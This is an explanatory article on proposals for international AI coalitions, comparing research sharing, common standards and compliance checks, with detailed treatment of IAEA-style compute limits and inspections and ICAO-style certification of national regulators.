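# International coalitions for sharing AI research and enforcing common safety rules

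## What an international AI coalition is meant to do

An international AI coalition is a group of governments, sometimes with companies, that accept shared obligations on artificial intelligence. Most proposals for such a coalition concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Members would do some mix of three things: share research, agree on common standards for safety and ethics, and ensure that everyone complies. As of December 2026, no international body does all three for frontier AI. Governments have held summits, endorsed non-binding declarations and linked their model-testing institutes in a network, while researchers and officials have proposed many stronger arrangements.

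### Three jobs that come apart

Organisations in other fields do one of these jobs without the others. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example for research. Its member states pool money for accelerators that none could afford alone. CERN has historically concentrated on fundamental science, as the London policy institute Chatham House points out, and has left technical standards and benchmarks to others.

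Standards can also exist with nobody to enforce them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for products from screws to software, and have begun to write them for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) found little help for those applying these early AI standards, and little oversight or certification.

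A body that only checks compliance is harder to find, because inspectors need a rule to check against. The closest example is the safeguards work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a promise most of those states made in a separate treaty. The agency also publishes safety standards and shares nuclear know-how, but its inspections do not depend on either.

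An argument for one of these jobs therefore does not justify the other two. A government might help fund a joint laboratory but refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### Cross-border harm and racing

Most proposals for a coalition start from two problems. The first is that harm from one country's AI can cross borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a second, where a customer uses it to attack a hospital network in a third. Ho and colleagues cite dangerous chemistry, synthetic biology and cyberweapons as capabilities that malicious users could turn on targets anywhere. They conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that passes it. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The country that hosts a developer collects much of the revenue but bears only part of the damage, so it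 has reason to regulate less than would be best for the world as a whole.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, governments agreed that "many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature". Other risks are local. A biased hiring tool that a local employer uses on local applicants, for example, is a matter for the local regulator. Ho and colleagues would confine an international body mainly to advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but they admit that the line is hard to draw because the frontier models of one year are widely available the next.

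The other problem is racing, in which each developer fears that caution will make it lose its lead. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each could spend three more months on safety tests. If one expects its rival to skip the tests, it gains little by running its own, because it would fall behind and the rival's untested model would go on sale anyway, while if it expects the rival to test, it can pull ahead by skipping. Both therefore skip the tests, although both might prefer that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Governments can fall into it as easily as companies, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness.

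The argument's weakness is that it assumes a developer or government cares more about keeping its lead than about being harmed by an accident. If an untested model is likely enough to hurt the country that builds it, caution is the better choice whatever its rival does. Ho and colleagues allow for this when they write that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of major powers. A coalition's job depends largely on how far its members believe this. Convinced governments mainly need to coordinate, while unconvinced ones need a way to detect and punish cheating.

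Each of the three jobs addresses part of this dilemma. A common standard delays both developers equally, so caution no longer changes who is ahead. Compliance checks give each side evidence that the other is keeping the agreement, and without that evidence the dilemma returns. Shared research reduces what developers give up by being cautious. Safety research is a public good, useful to those who did not pay for it, and private firms tend to underfund such goods.

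Some governments take part in international AI coalitions for reasons other than safety. Many want access to the technology, and the computing power and training to use it. Before the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Companies have an interest in harmonisation, which means making national rules alike so that one set of evidence satisfies several regulators.

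### What binds whom

News reports often call any international text an "agreement", which hides large differences in legal force.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it does not normally bind companies directly. Each government has to pass or apply its own laws to extend the treaty's obligations to firms on its territory. According to Chatham House, the treaty that established CERN gives the laboratory legal immunities and direct government funding, which shield it from political pressure. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body open to every country, also has a founding agreement, which 29 countries signed in July 2026.

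A political declaration creates no legal duties, so a government that endorses one and then ignores it risks only embarrassment. This makes declarations quick to approve, whereas ratifying a treaty commonly takes years. Five days before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Council of the European Union opened a *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and filed it as "Approval of an NBI", a non-binding instrument. Public promises by companies are also non-binding unless a law or contract makes them enforceable.

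A technical standard is a document of definitions, procedures and tests, usually written by expert committees. It is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a law cites it, a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator accepts it as proof of good practice.

National and European Union (EU) laws bind companies directly, including foreign companies that sell in the territory. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But legislatures can also change these laws. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report, but let its transparency rules take effect on 2 August. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to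 certain models before release, with an explicit provision that this does not create a licensing requirement. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), most risk management for advanced AI is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law.

The stronger proposals use these instruments in sequence. States sign a treaty that obliges them to pass laws, and those laws require companies to meet a technical standard. If any step fails, the companies are not bound.

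### The four models of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, produced the first widely used classification of possible institutions. They listed eight functions that an international effort might perform, four on research and access and four on rules and enforcement. They then grouped these functions into four idealised bodies.

| Model | Function | Precedents | Main difficulties |
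|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Political pressure; little existing research |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set international standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; IAEA; Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
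| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy frontier AI and give members access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that also has dangerous uses |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research on a large scale | CERN; the ITER fusion project | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

Of the three jobs, the Safety Project does research, and the Governance Organization sets standards and perhaps handles compliance. The Collaborative is useful to a coalition mostly as an inducement, because a country that wants the technology accepts the rules that come with it. The Commission does none of the three jobs in full, but it helps states agree on the facts, and without that agreement they have little reason to accept a standard.

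Ho and colleagues say that an international body would "possibly" monitor compliance, and they describe several ways to do it. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive version, an international body examines whether each country has adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues warn that it is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring. They don't claim that their four bundles are the best ones, and they expect some bodies to combine several.

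More than three years later, governments have come closer to building the Commission than any of the other models, and two efforts now resemble it. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had over 100 expert contributors, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel, which presented its first report in July 2026. Neither makes policy recommendations. The UN panel's co-chairs said that recommendations would politicise its evidence, which is close to the advice of Ho and colleagues that a Commission be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". This restraint probably also explains why governments adopted this model first, since they give up nothing by receiving a report.

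### Why the United States and China are at the centre

A coalition can restrain frontier AI only if it includes, or can influence, the countries where companies build it, which in late 2026 are chiefly the United States and China. The UN panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, puts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15% in China, with the remaining tenth spread across all other countries. The gap is smaller for notable models. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, counts 59 for the United States and 35 for China for 2025. The computing figures are the better guide to who could train the next frontier model, because a notable model need not be a frontier model.

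These shares limit what any coalition can achieve through its membership alone. A coalition without the United States or China would govern about a tenth of this computing power. One that included the United States but not China would cover three-quarters of it, but would exclude the rival that American opponents of regulation have most reason to cite. A handful of smaller countries also have influence because they hold key positions in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

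Poor relations between the United States and China make it hard to build an international institution. Chatham House describes the two countries as arguably in a "new cold war" that feeds a technological arms race, and judges that founding an international body is arguably harder now than it was just after the Second World War. The two governments still talk, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

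### The summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments have mainly discussed this subject at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023. The fifth will take place in Geneva in June 2027, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

- Bletchley Park, November 2023: a declaration by 28 countries and the EU, with both the United States and China among them, and the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes at the same time.
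- Seoul, May 2024: a statement in which 27 countries and the EU undertook to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, which the UK Government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them the Chinese firm Zhipu, made separate safety commitments. In the extreme case, the UK Government said, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The network of institutes now called NAAIMES also goes back to Seoul.
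- Paris, February 2025: a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and a platform for public-interest AI projects. The list that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has 60 signatories, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, as the magazine Down To Earth reported in *AI Summit 2025* (2025).
- New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with a set of voluntary platforms and guidelines. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The United States and China are both on the list.

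The number of signatories grew from 29 to 92, but the statements became less specific. The Seoul thresholds are the clearest example. Ministers there named capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as meaningfully helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and wanted proposals ready to discuss by the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and only takes note of the earlier voluntary commitments. The New Delhi declaration has none either, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The companies' promises had more visible results. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. But each company writes its own framework and so decides for itself how much risk is too much.

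## Binding limits checked by inspectors, on the nuclear model

The most demanding proposals would let an international body, instead of each company, decide how much risk a frontier model may pose. Governments would agree to a legal limit on AI training, and inspectors would check that every member complies. Supporters usually cite the IAEA as the example to follow, because its inspectors have visited nuclear plants around the world since the 1960s.

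### The argument

The argument for binding limits starts from the claim that some AI would be dangerous no matter who built it or where, but its supporters worry about different dangers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is concerned with national security, especially models that could help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are concerned with AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, which they believe could cause human extinction. How much failure a coalition can tolerate depends on the danger. An agreement that stopped nine out of ten dangerous training runs would do a lot to prevent misuse but almost nothing to prevent extinction, since the tenth run would be enough to cause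 it.

The next premise is that national law applies only within a country's borders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A legal limit also needs something inspectors can count. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so most proposals limit the compute used in training. This is practical only if the chips are scarce, and Belfield argues that they are scarcer than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. State-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly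 one in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore phones and laptops.

If all of this is right, a limit on training compute should bind every country, and outsiders should check that each country complies. The premise about chips is the weakest. It holds only while more dangerous models need more compute, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms could make it false.

### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

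Governments first tried to agree on something much stronger than the IAEA, and failed. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

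Under its Statute, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, can supply materials, equipment and services for civilian nuclear projects. In exchange, a state that takes this help accepts safeguards on it. At first the safeguards covered only these projects and whatever else a state chose to submit.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to place all their nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined.

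### How safeguards work

A government first declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each facility is laid out. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, it must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

The operator of each facility then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. At the end of a period it measures its stock, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

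material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A gap in the accounts can mean theft, diversion or just imprecise measurement. Inspectors judge it against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing. Accounting alone cannot always detect such amounts. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its books could be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no plutonium is missing.

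For this reason the agency also seals containers, runs cameras and sends inspectors. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Scher and colleagues count over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. All this is fairly cheap, since the agency's regular budget in the mid-2020s is somewhat over €400 million a year and safeguards take a little more than a third of it.

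If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board votes on whether the state is in "non-compliance". If it finds that it is, it must report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, as VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains. The IAEA's Statute also requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for materials back and suspend a state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the whole UN or authorise force, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

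### The record, case by case

India, which never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them, in particular that the buyer accept safeguards. The group has no inspectors and no treaty, but it gives countries that want nuclear technology a reason to cooperate with the IAEA.

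Iraq exposed the largest gap in the system. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at a site they already visited. They had missed the programme largely because their job was to verify declarations. In 1997 the Board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. It requires them to declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice and take environmental samples. If inspectors find no sign of hidden material with this extra access, the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, reported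 that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government cooperates. It built six bombs in secret, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors visited the old sites and used production records to work out how much uranium the plants could have enriched. They found no sign that South Africa had hidden any.

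In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating but could not stop it. Soon after the country's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm.

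Iran is the most important case for the present state of the system. The IAEA Board first referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme and extra inspections in exchange for the removal of sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. Meanwhile, the IAEA investigated uranium traces it had found at undeclared sites, and in 2025 it concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

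An IAEA (2025) resolution lists five resolutions that the Board had passed since 2020 asking Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. MyJoyOnline reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The UK government (2025) told the Board that the resolution put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later.

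Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites since. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an understanding on inspection procedures with Iran's foreign minister that September, but told the Board in November that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). In June 2026 the agency called itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Its last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, and it cannot say how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

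The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Al-Monitor (2026) named Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. Since Russia and China can veto any new measure in the Council, the referral mostly serves as pressure. It had not worked by late November, when Iran was still refusing access to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the latest quarter inspectors saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.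 and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States and three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

VCDNP counts six cases of non-compliance by 2022. Detection has improved since Iraq, but enforcement has always depended on what the great powers wanted. It is harder to establish whether the regime as a whole has worked. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and four of them (Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside the NPT. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number down. This is plausible, though many countries that did not acquire nuclear weapons also had American protection or little wish for a bomb. This would be a good record for an agreement meant to limit misuse of AI. It would not be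 enough for Scher and colleagues, because they hold that a single superintelligence anywhere would be comparable to a full-scale nuclear war.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield's proposal copies the IAEA most closely. An International AI Agency would write standards for the safe development of frontier AI and monitor and inspect compliance, checking individual companies and data centres as the IAEA checks individual plants. It would also promote research and access, to give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

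Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. National AI security institutes evaluate new frontier models.
2. The institutes build a network to share data and test models together.
3. Governments turn the shared methods into common standards at the AI summits.
4. The agency monitors compliance, at first simply by comparing what companies publish with what they promised.
5. Inspectors try out audits of the largest data centres, perhaps limited to randomly chosen racks of chips to protect trade secrets.

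By December 2026 governments have completed roughly the first two steps of the plan. The institutes test models and have their network, NAAIMES, but after Seoul the summits dropped the risk thresholds that Belfield had counted on as the starting point for standards. In January 2025 President Trump also revoked the US order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a national rule the plan was meant to build on.

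Including China as a member would reduce the risk that one side undercuts the other, but Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could not inspect China, the rival its members worry about most. It could use access to chips as a reward, an idea Belfield develops in a companion proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement.

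### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow frontier development to continue unless tests show it to be too dangerous. AI security institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would review the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each uses. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would make no exception for an international laboratory.

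Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold. The proposals they reviewed put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, according to Belfield's figures.

A conditional treaty is easier for governments to accept than a ban, but it depends on tests that nobody fully trusts. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's 2024 view that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They also expect some tests to require such deep access that only the institute in the developer's home country can run them. An American institute would then decide whether an American company has to stop, and China would have to trust its decision. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might ease the suspicion, but governments would still be responsible for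 enforcing the pause.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles and is the strictest and most detailed of the three proposals. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely, but people could keep using existing models.

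An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would do the daily work of tracking chips, coordinating inspections and proposing changes to the limits. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries would join as non-voting members, though the Council could later give some of them seats on the Council.

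The draft sets limits on training and on the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored facilities. The last column of the table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach each training limit.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | 7.3 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | 7.3 days to 2 years |
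| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | 73 days |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | 2 years |

The chip limit is 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or the equivalent. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anything larger has to stand in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of that capacity. The largest unmonitored cluster therefore delivers

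16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Dividing 10²⁴ by this rate gives about 63 million seconds, or two years. The same cluster would need 40 years to match GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure.

These margins hold only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that pace, a model that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take eight months next year and 81 days the year after. The draft therefore also prohibits research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the compute limit last.

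The limit is also well below the amount of compute companies already use to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had been trained above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Since anyone can download some of these, the draft doesn't require their withdrawal and only limits how much further they may be trained.

Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the chip limit. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues take as their model here, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. The draft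 partly makes up for these vetoes with continuous monitoring at declared sites, which needs no Council vote, and with the two countries' own intelligence services.

Penalties begin with extra monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, a member may take "protective actions" against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence, inside the coalition or outside it. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint US–China declaration and secure communication channels.

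### How far the analogy holds

Nuclear inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The NPT exempts the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from full safeguards, and the IAEA inspects only what they volunteer. An AI agency would instead have to begin with the United States and China. The better precedents are the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which Scher and colleagues draw on for much of their text. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Superpowers can evidently admit each other's inspectors, but they can also withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 when it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of cheating.

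Enforcement between such powers is weaker still. The draft agreement asks members not to treat a measured strike on their data centres as a provocation. Either government would very probably treat it as one, so in practice the threat would apply only to weaker countries. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for protective action, but the aftermath counts against using force in this way. Before the strikes, inspectors could estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and nearly eighteen months later they do not know where it is. Chips are also portable, so a government that expected a strike could move them.

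Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspections than it first appears. Companies build frontier AI, and they would resist inspectors who might learn their secrets. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason in the 1990s. But private chemical firms are subject to international inspections, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its own companies comply. Scher and colleagues add that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. A treaty on AI would need similar national laws, but they would cover only a handful of companies, five to ten by Belfield's estimate.

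A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI is intangible software, while uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh and seal. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips by 2030. That answers the objection for large training runs, but not for models that have been stolen or published, because there is no equivalent of material accounting for a file that anyone can duplicate. An AI agency would have to act before or during training, and every powerful model that becomes public before an agreement takes effect permanently reduces what the agreement can achieve.

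Nuclear limits also stay valid for longer than compute limits. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. A compute threshold is a guess about danger that better algorithms make obsolete, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise such thresholds every couple of months. A limit on training also doesn't cover the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. That judgement holds up poorly now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors would increasingly have to know what chips are computing, as well as whether they are training a new model.

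The IAEA took about fifteen years from its founding to establish comprehensive inspections, and another twenty-five to add the Additional Protocol. Belfield expects an AI agency to need years or decades as well, which may be too slow if AI keeps advancing at its present rate. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for registering chips would be fast enough, but governments would accept such a deadline only if they were already alarmed. Critics of the analogy point out that states broadly agreed on the nuclear danger by 1957 and do not yet agree on the danger from AI. Belfield answers that evaluations of each new generation of models will supply the missing evidence.

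## Certifying countries' regulators, on the aviation model

A less intrusive design leaves the inspection of AI companies to national governments and has an international body check the governments. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits countries' regulators but not their airlines. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for frontier AI, called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify countries whose own regulation meets the common standard.

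### What the certificate would cover

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards with national regulators and certify the countries that meet them. Its assessors would check whether a country has passed the required laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. A certified country would have to license frontier models above a compute threshold (for example, 10²⁴ FLOP), the companies that train them, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP rather than license it.

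The scheme leaves out military AI, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer. It also keeps foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets, because American officials would examine American developers, Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, and the IAIO would examine only the officials' work. That makes the scheme easier for both governments to accept than nuclear-style inspections, but every other member would have to trust what the two regulators report. A small country with no regulator of its own could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish any violations itself.

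### One country without a certificate

Suppose a country has one frontier developer and a ministry that approves whatever the developer submits. The IAIO's assessors find that nobody at the ministry can test a model, and they refuse the certificate.

The developer can then no longer sell its model in certified countries that have adopted the import rule. Other firms lose sales too, since the rule covers any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. A local carmaker that used the model to design its brakes would have to redo the work with a model from a certified country or stop selling cars in those countries.

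If the members also restrict exports, the country loses access to their advanced chips, AI models and AI products. The developer can keep using the chips it has, but it will struggle to replace or add to them, because few companies make them. To end the restrictions, the government has to build a competent regulator, or let the IAIO monitor the developer and act on what it finds.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. Governments usually hope that others will punish rule-breakers. With this condition, a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certificate, so members would punish by default. But such an agreement is harder to start, and Trager and colleagues accept that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

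The chip restrictions look more practical than the import rule, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but cannot tell by inspecting a brake which AI model its designer used. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The threat of trade restrictions is also weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States has a huge home market and designs most of the chips that members would withhold, so other countries could do little to punish it.

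### From the Chicago Convention to the audits

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, in about a month and signed it on 7 December 1944. The treaty gives each country sovereignty over its own airspace, so an airline needs a foreign government's permission to run scheduled flights there. Governments later used that permission to enforce safety rules.

ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. Under Article 38, a country that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO then tells the other members.

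Article 33 requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, a Thai aircraft might need a separate certificate for every country it visited. But the rule works only if governments know that other countries really apply the standards, and for decades they had no systematic way to find out.

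The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments oversee aviation safety. Its auditors examine a government's laws, staff and resources, and ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says they do not audit airlines or airports. They work through a long list of questions, and the country's score is the percentage with satisfactory answers. If a regulator's oversight is seriously inadequate, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". This does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, where anyone can look up a country's scores.

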